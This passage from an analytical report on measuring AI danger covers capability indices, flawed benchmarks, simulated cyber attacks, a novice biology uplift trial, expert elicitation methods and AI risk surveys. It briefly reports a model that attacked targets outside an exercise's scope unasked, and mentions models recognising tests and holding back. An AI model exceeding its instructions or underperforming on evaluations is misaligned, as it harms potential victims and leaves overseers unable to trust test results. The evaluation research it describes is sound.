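Developers can also build their own versions. METR used Anthropic's when it investigated how far AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders would struggle to check the wider conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the report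 relied on.

An index of general capability is also a weak measure of danger, because a model with unusual skill in virology and average skill elsewhere could get an unremarkable score.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, relies more on expert description. Its AI Capability Indicators, launched in 2025, cover nine areas of human ability, including language, problem solving and handling objects. For each area, experts described five levels, from problems AI has already solved to performance that matches the full range of human ability. They then judged which level the best current systems had reached, using benchmarks where suitable ones existed.

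A description is easier to understand than an index score, and experts can account for weaknesses that no benchmark covers. But a second panel might place the same system at a different level. Five levels are also too few to separate leading models that differ by a few months of progress. The OECD designed the scales mainly to help governments think about education and work, so a high level in language does not imply a particular danger. A similar scale for dangerous capabilities would need levels that describe what a person could do with the system's help, and experts would still need evidence to assign a system to a level.

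### Faults in the benchmarks themselves

Any index inherits its benchmarks' errors, which can be large. SWE-bench Verified, which developers long used as a standard test of programming, has 500 software problems from real open-source projects. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. OpenAI found that at least 59.4% of these, about 82 problems or a sixth of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A system that solved every problem correctly could therefore score well below 100%. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which raises scores.

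These faults work in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. They also affect models differently. A model that has memorised the accepted answer can pass a faulty test that a model writing its own solution would fail, so the weaker model could score higher.

The mathematics test FrontierMath also had errors. Epoch AI, which runs it, found them in 42% of the problems and released a corrected version in June 2026. Scores on the old and new versions are not strictly comparable, so an assessment body that reports progress on the test needs to state which version the scores come from. The correction is a good sign, like the scheduled revisions to ozone depletion potentials, but it also shows how long errors can go unnoticed in a test written by specialists.

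### Simulated network attacks

Some evaluators simulate harmful acts to try to get closer to measuring real harm. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, uses cyber ranges, which are artificial computer networks that an AI agent can attack without hurting anyone. The agent has to chain together many steps, such as finding a weakness, gaining access to one machine and using it to reach others. AISI reports how much of the attack the agent completes, or the share of attempts in which it reaches the goal.

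Completion rates can still distinguish between leading models. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on the institute's tests of a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber safeguards switched off. The model completed a simulated attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model whose time horizon METR could not determine precisely.

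However, nobody had asked either model to carry out this attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the exercise. The rates therefore reflect both the models' ability to attack and their inclination to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol may be less able than Astra, less willing to exceed its instructions, or both. The combined rate is useful for assessing the risk of loss of control, but assessing the risk from criminals calls for each model's success rate when a person asks it to attack.

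A completion rate also doesn't measure how often a model would succeed in attacking real companies, whose networks differ in their defences and whose defenders may notice an intruder and respond. A simulation can include some of this, but the more realistic its designers make it, the more the result depends on their choices. Two institutes with different simulated networks could report very different rates for the same model without either having made a mistake.

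### A laboratory trial with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people an AI system, withhold it from others, and compare how they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a real laboratory on five tasks that modelled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

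The main outcome, which the team announced in advance, was completing the three core tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The measured uplift was slightly negative, but chance could easily produce a difference this small. The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

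So few people finished that the team later pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. The model estimated that AI made people 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and gave about an 85% probability that the true effect was positive.

Careful readers could draw different conclusions from this trial. A reassuring one is that benchmark scores exaggerate the danger from novices, because so much laboratory skill is practical. The models had done well on biology benchmarks but did not help participants on the outcome the researchers had chosen beforehand. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Those with AI thought less of its help as the weeks went on, and the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and materials. Even under the later, more favourable analysis, an effect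 larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely.

Another reader might find the same results more worrying. Only nine people completed the main outcome, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and grew cells successfully about six days earlier on average. Forty per cent of that group never uploaded an image for the AI to analyse, so more skilled users might have gained more. With more time or better models, some of the partial progress could have turned into success.

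Both readers understand the statistics but weigh the results differently. The first gives more weight to the outcome announced in advance, which protects against researchers searching the data for a pattern they like. The second gives more weight to the partial results because the main outcome contains so little information. They may also disagree about how much uplift is alarming. If only a handful of people would attempt such a thing, multiplying their chance of success by 1.4 might add little risk, but it could matter a lot if one success could cause a pandemic.

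The age of the models makes the dispute harder to settle. Participants began with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only in the final weeks. All of these are now well behind the best models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and they expect novices to get better at using AI. Both readers could accept that mid-2025 models gave novices at most a modest advantage and still disagree about the models of late 2026.

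Of the candidates here, this trial comes closest to measuring actual harm, although it left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. It is also the hardest to repeat, because a team following the published methods would need a laboratory, more than a hundred volunteers and several months. The trial also does not distinguish between the best systems, because participants could switch freely between models. An assessment body could occasionally use trials like this to check whether cheaper tests predict real uplift, but it could not wait for a new trial each time a developer releases a model.

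### Joint testing between countries

Governments have begun to work on making results repeatable. Their main forum began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it agreed to focus more on measurement and to rename itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* adds that the UK took over as coordinator. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States.

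The network ran its first joint testing exercise in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The third tested AI agents, and the network published its results in July 2025. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity among the exercise's subjects. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). UK AISI's list of participants includes every current member except the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

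These exercises are meant to improve testing methods, and the network has also published a document on best practice. It has not produced an agreed score for danger, but common methods would remove some disagreements. Shared software also helps. METR has replaced its own testing system with Inspect, an open-source system that the UK institute developed, so others can more easily run a test in the same way.

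Official guidance would probably be most useful if it covered the choices that change results without anyone noticing. Evaluators need to report the benchmark version, the instructions, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts and the compute limit. They also need a rule for handling cheating. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published the result under all three rules, so readers who reject its standard rule can use another. Similarly, reporting each greenhouse gas separately lets critics of the 100-year convention use a different one.

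Suppose laboratories in Singapore and London test the same model on the same tasks and report success rates of 40% and 41%. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on who ran the test, and it makes it less likely that an accident or a hidden choice by one laboratory explains the result. A sceptical government could then stop arguing about whether the test was run competently.

Agreement between the two laboratories would not prove that the test measures danger. If the answer key is wrong, both will mark correct answers as failures. If the model memorised the problems, both will overestimate its ability, and if it recognises the test and holds back, both may underestimate it. The modellers at Würzburg gave the same warning about their ozone results. A disagreement can be more informative. If one laboratory got 40% and the other 60%, they could change one part of the set-up at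 a time until they found the cause.

Agreement between tests would be more persuasive if the tests had different weaknesses. If a model did much better than its predecessors on a simulated network, helped novices in a controlled trial and had a longer time horizon, no single flaw could easily explain all three results. Climate scientists combined different kinds of evidence in a similar way, but they were using all of it to estimate one quantity, climate sensitivity. The three AI tests produce a completion rate, a ratio between two groups of novices and a number of hours, and nobody has a formula for combining these into an estimate of harm.

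## The case for combining expert judgements by rule

A minister who asks how likely an AI-assisted attack is will get an answer, even if nobody has measured the danger. The answer may be "unlikely" or "a serious possibility", and it will rest on somebody's private guess. Advocates of expert elicitation argue that if experts are going to guess anyway, an assessment body should collect the guesses openly, test the people who make them, and combine them by a rule it chose in advance. Its members can then disagree about how large the danger is, as long as they agree on the procedure and accept the result as their joint finding. The statistician Roger Cooke calls this "rational consensus".

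Nuclear safety experts developed much of this approach because they needed probabilities for accidents that had never happened. *Expert opinion in risk analysis*, a paper on a major US reactor study, argues that some events are too rare or too severe for experiments and observation to establish how they would unfold, so the best available information comes from the people who have studied them.

### How nuclear regulators came to use expert panels

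For decades, US officials judged reactor safety mainly by cautious design rules, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In the early 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, paid for a three-year study of the odds of a meltdown. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over as regulator in 1975, says in its history *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that some officials hoped the study would prove reactors safe.

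The study's engineers used fault trees, which start from a disaster and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and event trees, which start from a first fault and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails. Both replace a question nobody can answer, such as how often a core melts, with many smaller ones, such as how often a pump fails. If two pumps each fail once in 100 demands and fail independently, both fail once in 10,000. But if a fire also disables both pumps once in 1,000 demands, which engineers call a common cause failure, both fail about 11 times as often.

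When the study came out in 1975, the NRC announced that someone living near a reactor had a one in five billion chance per year of a fatal injury from a reactor accident. Critics attacked the calculations, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) concluded that the method was sound but that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The group blamed thin data, poor statistics and an inadequate treatment of common cause failures, and could not tell whether the study's estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too high or too low. Interviewed for *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right without anyone being able to measure whether they were.

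*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, a later review by the consulting firm Science Applications, Inc., estimated that the study's average risk for reactors was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. If so, the engineers were far too confident in their estimates.

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable (Hendrie, 1979). Staff could still use the study to compare designs or types of accident. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a small loss of coolant and mistakes by its operators. The study had identified both as important contributors to the risk, so its ranking of dangers proved more useful than its estimate of overall risk.

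Lewis and colleagues had accepted that analysts with enough expertise could fill gaps in the data with "credible subjective probabilities". The NRC's next big study, NUREG-1150, covered five plants and set up a formal process for obtaining these probabilities. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG--1150* describes the process as a response to the Lewis review and to a later committee's comments on a draft. Panels of experts addressed questions that, according to *Analysis of core damage frequency from internal events*, fault trees, statistics and simulation could not resolve. Hora and Iman (1989) explain that the organisers chose experts with diverse opinions and used established methods to elicit their probabilities.

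The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the Lewis group, still doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that a meltdown was much less likely than experience alone could establish. A thousand reactor-years without a meltdown make a yearly risk of 1% very unlikely, but they cannot distinguish a risk of one in 10,000 from one in a million. Choosing between those figures depends on the model and the experts' judgement.

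### Three procedures

In a Delphi exercise, a facilitator sends every expert the same questions, and each answers separately and gives reasons. The facilitator then circulates the answers and reasons without names, and the experts revise their own answers. This can continue for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the feedback shares evidence that only one expert knew. However, experts may move towards the middle answer only because it is the middle, which would make the final agreement look more meaningful than it is.

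Newer versions try to avoid this by dropping agreement as a goal. Under the IDEA protocol, a modified Delphi, experts make an estimate, discuss it to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, and then make a second estimate privately. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically.

Cooke's classical model adds a test in which experts answer "seed" questions from their own field alongside the real ones. The analysts know the answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), for example, only the analysts had these answers, and experts who did better on the seed questions had more weight in the food price forecasts.

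For each seed question, an expert typically gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These three values create four intervals. Over many questions, the truth should fall in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The calibration score measures how well the expert's record fits that pattern:

calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ))

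N is the number of seed questions, pᵢ is the share of answers that should fall in interval i, and sᵢ is the share that did. The right-hand side uses a chi-squared distribution to approximate the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

Suppose the first expert's ten answers fall 1, 4, 5 and 0 in the four intervals, which gives her a calibration score of about 0.68. A second expert gives ranges that are too narrow, so his answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, and his score is about 0.002. The model weights each expert by calibration multiplied by informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges, so nobody can do well just by giving enormous ranges. But even if the second expert's ranges are three times as informative, the first expert gets more than 100 times his weight. Experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight, as the review *Aggregating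 predictions from experts* (2019) notes. The analysts also choose the cutoff by a formula.

The third procedure is named after the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which designed it for estimating earthquake hazards. Specialists first agree on a shared set of data. In workshops, some act as proponents, defending rival models against challenges from colleagues. A team of integrators then builds a probability distribution that covers the defensible views, including those the integrators do not hold. Peer reviewers follow the work throughout, so they can object before the result is final.

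NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) describes the aim as representing the "center, body, and range of the technical community's views". If most seismologists think a fault can produce an earthquake of magnitude 7 at most, but a minority makes a good case for 7.5, the final distribution has to give 7.5 some weight. The experts can still disagree about the magnitude, as long as they accept that the distribution represents the field fairly.

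This suits an assessment body well, since its members could sign such a statement without changing their minds. But the integrators have to decide which views are defensible. Seismologists at least share theory and earthquake records to judge this by. AI experts would probably disagree about whether the range should include a near-zero or a very high probability of losing control of AI.

### Four answers from three estimates

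Suppose that three experts put the probability of some harm at 1%, 5% and 30%, and someone has to combine their estimates. The table shows the result under four rules, and how it changes if the most optimistic expert lowers their estimate or the most pessimistic expert raises theirs. The weighted average gives the experts weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, in that order.

| Rule | 1%, 5%, 30% | 0.1%, 5%, 30% | 1%, 5%, 60% |
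|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 12% | 11.7% | 22% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.5% |
| Weighted average | 4.7% | 4.1% | 7.7% |

The plain average treats each expert as equally likely to be right. For rare harms, it depends mostly on the highest estimate, and whether another expert answers 1% or 0.1% barely affects the average.

A panel that uses the median assumes that its middle estimate is the best guide and that it doesn't matter how far away the others are. This limits the effect of one wild estimate, but it also limits the influence of one expert who knows something the others don't.

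The geometric mean of odds converts each probability into odds, multiplies the three together and takes the cube root. Here the odds are 1/99, 5/95 and 30/70, which give combined odds of about 0.061, or a probability of 5.8%. This rule compares odds by ratio, so a tenfold difference between small probabilities counts as large. An expert who confidently gives a tiny probability can pull the result down a long way, which is fine if the confidence is justified.

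Performance weights assume that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the real one. In the example, the best performer happened to be the optimist. If the optimist's and pessimist's weights were swapped, the same rule would give 22.1%.

A government that would require a costly safeguard if the combined estimate were 10% or more would act on the plain average but not on the other three results in the first column. The rule can therefore decide the policy, so an assessment body should choose it before seeing any estimates. It should also publish the individual estimates, because readers cannot tell from any of the four results that the experts differed by a factor of 30.

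### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Cooke's method takes more work than a plain average, so it needs to perform better. In an early comparison across 45 cases, it beat the plain average in 44. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the comparison used the method's own scoring formula on the same seed questions that had set the weights. Both choices favoured Cooke's method.

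A fairer test holds some questions back. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) did this in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* for 49 studies with 516 experts, on subjects from volcanoes to bioterrorism. In a study with ten seed questions, they set the weights using eight and scored the result on the other two, then repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance weights got the higher combined score for calibration and informativeness in 42 of the 49 studies.

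However, the weighted panels were somewhat worse calibrated, with an average score of 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. They performed better overall because their ranges were narrower. That is probably a good trade-off for a company forecasting food prices, but it looks less attractive for a government that mainly wants to avoid ruling out a catastrophe by mistake.

Cooke and his co-authors also tested whether some experts are better than others or just luckier. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If only luck separated the experts, their average calibration should have exceeded 95% of the shuffled results in two or three studies, but it did so in 20. Most experts were poorly calibrated, and only 133 of the 516 passed a conventional statistical test. This is a good reason not to assume that distinguished scientists can put sensible numbers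 on their own uncertainty.

The weights are much less reliable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received weight in at least one trial run. For seven of them, the weight ranged from none to all of it, depending on which 13 questions the analysts used. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results validate the method, not any particular set of weights. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports a more basic criticism by Bolger and Rowe, who argue that ten seed questions are too few to show whether someone is calibrated. By their calculation, detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements.

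Cooke was also testing a method he had invented. Overall, the evidence supports testing experts and discounting those who do very badly, but it gives much less reason to rank the good ones.

### From benchmark scores to estimates of harm

Researchers have started to apply these methods to AI by splitting a path to harm into steps, much as the reactor engineers did. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, describe an attack in which criminals trick an employee of a large company into giving them access, install malicious software and steal data or money. A simple version of the calculation is:

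yearly damage = groups × attempts per group × P(access) × P(malware works) × P(goal reached) × damage per success

Each probability assumes that the attackers have completed the earlier steps. Suppose that 20 groups each make five attempts a year, the three probabilities are 30%, 25% and 40%, and each successful attack causes $10 million in damage. The expected damage is $30 million a year. If an AI model raises the malware's chance of working from 25% to 35% and changes nothing else, the expected damage rises to $42 million a year.

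Murray and his co-authors ran a pilot study of only the malware step. They used Cybench, a benchmark of 40 security puzzles, because it records how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. They picked five puzzles with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. Experts then estimated the chance that the criminals would create working malware if a given puzzle was the hardest the AI model could solve. The starting point, without an AI model, was 25%. The experts followed the IDEA protocol and had 15 minutes for each puzzle.

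The experts thought that models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, would raise the chance of success to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to between 40% and 65%.

Those ranges cover two groups of experts, who saw the same material but discussed it separately. For a puzzle that took the fastest humans about four hours, the usable estimates in one group were 55%, 40% and 60% before discussion and 60%, 55% and 60% after it. In the other group, they went from 35% and 32% to 33% and 33%. Discussion brought estimates closer together within each group, but the gap between the groups remained.

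The more worried group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve such puzzles would help them a lot. The other group replied that each puzzle is an isolated problem, while real malware has to cope with many connected ones. The experts accepted the benchmark results but disagreed about whether they were valid evidence of what criminals could do. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this kind would not help. Elicitation did not settle the disagreement, but it identified the source, and a trial with human users could now test who is right.

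The numbers deserve little weight. Of 20 people invited, seven answered every question, and the team excluded two of those seven for misreading what they were asked. Some participants felt that seeing the puzzles in order of difficulty raised their estimates. They also made different assumptions about the company's defences and about whether the model could solve a puzzle once or every time.

A follow-up, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), extends the approach to whole attacks. Its risk models often contain tens of quantities, and experts estimate each at five levels of AI capability, in two rounds. With 30 quantities, each expert would make 300 estimates.

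### What the risk models still lack

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reports the results of a workshop with 22 experts. One problem it describes is that most current risk models treat uncertainty about each step as independent. The steps can be linked, just as one fire can disable both pumps, because an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at avoiding detection.

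The estimated chance that an attack succeeds can depend heavily on whether its steps are treated as independent. Suppose that an attack has three steps, and that for each one the chance of success is equally likely to be 20% or 80%, depending on how capable the AI model turns out to be. If the steps vary independently, the average chance of completing the attack is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%. If a capable model is good at all three steps and a weak one is bad at all three, the average chance is 26%, midway between 0.8% (0.2³) and 51.2% (0.8³). The experts' estimates for each step are the same in both cases. Modelling these relationships properly is difficult because there are many pairs of quantities that might be related: 10 pairs for five quantities, and 45 for ten.

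Risk models also add up only the scenarios that analysts have thought of, so several participants considered the totals to be lower bounds. The totals can help a government decide which safeguard to fund first, but they are poor evidence that a system is safe. Because most risk models describe a single moment, they miss how attackers and defenders respond to each other.

The workshop's answer was to build several risk models with different assumptions. If the models give different figures for yearly damage but all rank the same safeguard first, a government can still use the ranking. The NRC told its staff something similar in 1979.

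Experts are also hard to find, because few people understand both AI and the relevant kind of attack. Skilled general forecasters might help, but nobody knows whether their skill carries over to such technical questions. Researchers have also used AI models in place of experts. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), Cooke's weights helped limit the influence of unreliable models on a panel's answers. But Jackson and colleagues point out that it is circular to estimate the danger of AI systems with tools built from the same technology, particularly if those systems become able to recognise an evaluation and skew their answers.

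### Test questions when the harm has not happened

Engineers can check a flood model against flood records, but nobody can check an estimate of the risk of AI-assisted pandemics this way, because the data would have to come from the pandemics the estimate is meant to help prevent.

General knowledge questions are the easiest substitute. In one NRC elicitation of very rare events, experts practised on questions from an almanac to make them less overconfident. This training is useful, but experts who can judge their uncertainty about the length of a river may still be overconfident about computer viruses.

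Questions about AI progress would be closer to the subject. A panel could predict the next model's score on a private benchmark, or how often it will complete a simulated network attack, and learn the answers within months, which volcanologists can rarely do. But these questions test whether someone can predict capabilities, while the two groups in the malware study disagreed about what capabilities lead to. The answers would also tend to be correlated, since one unexpectedly strong model would make every cautious forecast wrong at once. Ten such questions might provide little more information about an expert's accuracy than two or three unrelated ones. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for related questions, but the correction cannot add the information that unrelated questions would have provided.

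Trials with human users are probably the best way to test how well experts predict. Jackson and her co-authors suggest using such trials to check individual parts of a risk model. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, far fewer novices succeeded than the researchers had planned for, with or without AI. Planning assumptions are not quite forecasts, but a panel that had predicted the result beforehand would have learned a lot about its members' judgement. There will not be many such trials, but an assessment body could learn more from each one by collecting its experts' predictions before the results come out.

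None of this would show whether an expert can tell a 1% risk from a 5% one. If a forecaster gives 20 independent events a 1% chance each, and the true chance of each is 5%, there is still a 36% probability that none of them happens and the forecasts look sensible. Von Hippel's doubt about reactors applies here too, because the small probabilities that governments care about most are also the hardest to test.

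For some questions there may be no experts to weight. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Granger Morgan, an engineering and public policy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, favours elicitation but separates topics on which experts have a basis for informed predictions from those on which they do not. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan also warns against treating it as a cheap alternative to doing the science. It is reasonable to ask a panel how likely malware is to work, since its members have seen a great deal of malware. Asking for the yearly probability that humans permanently lose control of AI is much harder to defend, and a panel that gives a figure anyway should at least say that nobody has tested its members on anything similar.

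## How expert panels on AI have fared

Several groups have asked experts for probabilities of harm from AI, and in some cases the outcomes are now known. The experts mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve, but they overestimated how much it would help novices with dangerous laboratory work, according to the one good test of that question. Nobody has been able to test their forecasts of catastrophes, which an assessment body would most want to rely on.

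### The Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted in three rounds in September, October and November 2025.

The team found participants through its own database of researchers and conference attendees, nominations by colleagues, professional networks, and a public form where people could nominate themselves. Participants needed either two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. The team could track responses only for the database and the nominations by colleagues, where 163 of the 826 people it invited (20%) completed the survey. Of all 272 participants, 214 finished all three rounds. Only 12 said they worked for a government and nine for a leading AI company. People who worry about AI are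 probably more likely to volunteer for a survey on its risks, as the team acknowledges.

The study covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. Experts rated harm only for the risks they knew about, so the number of experts rating each one ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Substantial" meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or comparable harm, such as the global collapse of democracy.

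Experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and organisations would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The table gives the results for the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Average severity without new safeguards (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe with them |
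|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing to release AI before it is safe. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse or accident. A model that helped someone make a biological weapon could fall under either of the last two categories.

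Without new safeguards, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With safeguards, five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm, and unemployment and inequality. None fell below 5%.

The broad definition of a catastrophe explains some of these startling figures. It includes both an existential threat to humanity and a loss of $100 billion. The team raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after pilot testing, because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. An expert who added up losses over five years could have counted $20 billion a year of AI-assisted fraud as catastrophic.

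The experts agreed most about who is vulnerable and who should act. They considered users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The team counted an item as consensus if at least 90% of ratings fell within one point of the median and more than 60% (50% according to the supplement) fell exactly on it. By this test, the experts reached consensus on 81% of the items with a median of "extremely vulnerable", but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

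Part of that gap comes from arithmetic. If the median on a five-point scale is 5, at least half of the experts must have chosen 5, so the item nearly passes the second requirement automatically. A median of 3 doesn't guarantee that half chose the same rating. An assessment body that used this rule would find consensus more easily on extreme statements than on moderate ones.

The experts agreed much less about priorities. All of them could choose up to three of the 24 risks as top concerns. The most popular choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of experts picked, about twice the share expected if everyone had picked three at random. Excessive reliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth for severity. Experts may worry more about risks outside their own field, or about harms that the severity scale missed.

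### The same average with different catastrophes

The median harm scores cluster around "substantial", yet experts differ sharply on how likely a catastrophe is. This is possible because experts with the same average score can assign very different probabilities to the extremes. If one expert puts all 100 points on "substantial" and another puts 20 on each of the five levels, both have an average of 3, but the first has ruled out a catastrophe and the second gives it a 20% chance.

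The study's overall results show the same pattern. False information and dangerous capabilities differ by only 0.05 points in average severity, but experts considered dangerous capabilities much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

The scale also treats its levels as equal steps, though each describes at least a hundred times as much harm as the one below. A 1% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, ten times the upper limit for "substantial" harm. So nearly all of the expected damage could come from the outcomes experts disagree about most. A panel could truthfully report that it expects substantial harm without mentioning the small chance of far larger losses, which matters most to a finance ministry.

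The margins of error do not show this disagreement either, because they describe only how precisely the average is estimated. For dangerous capabilities, Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. The average could be about 21% if every expert answered 21%, or if three quarters answered 2% and the rest answered 80%.

Saeri and colleagues also distinguish disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. They regard the disputes over vulnerability as mostly factual, because better evidence could show who is exposed to a risk. The disputes over responsibility are mostly about values. Experts may agree that a cloud provider rented out the computers used for a harmful system and still disagree about whether the provider should be held responsible. An assessment body could reasonably keep working on the factual disputes and hand the disputes about values to governments.

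Severity ratings depend on both factual and value judgments. The study gives the same rating to a million deaths and to permanent authoritarian rule, though the team suggests that the latter may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. Two experts who agreed on the probability of every event could therefore rate a risk differently because one values political freedom more highly, and better data on AI would not resolve that disagreement.

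The study also did not test its experts on questions with known answers, as Cooke's method does. The team chose risk specialists over people with forecasting records because generalists would struggle to compare 24 technical subjects. This is a sensible choice for identifying and explaining risks, but it means that the 21.5% summarizes what these experts believe, and nobody knows how often such beliefs turn out to be right.

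### A trigger that AI had already met

A panel can also say what would change its estimate. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate for 2028 was 0.3%.

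The experts then considered 13 scenarios in which AI had gained particular abilities. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes the test as 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work, which 57 virologists helped to write. The median expert thought such a result would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

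Most participants did not expect AI to match the team until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the researchers then ran the test with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the team by April 2025. AI had probably also met another of the 13 conditions, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

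The experts were more hopeful about safeguards. They put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if two protections were also in place. The first would require AI companies to keep their models' internals private and stop users from bypassing the safety rules. The second would require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

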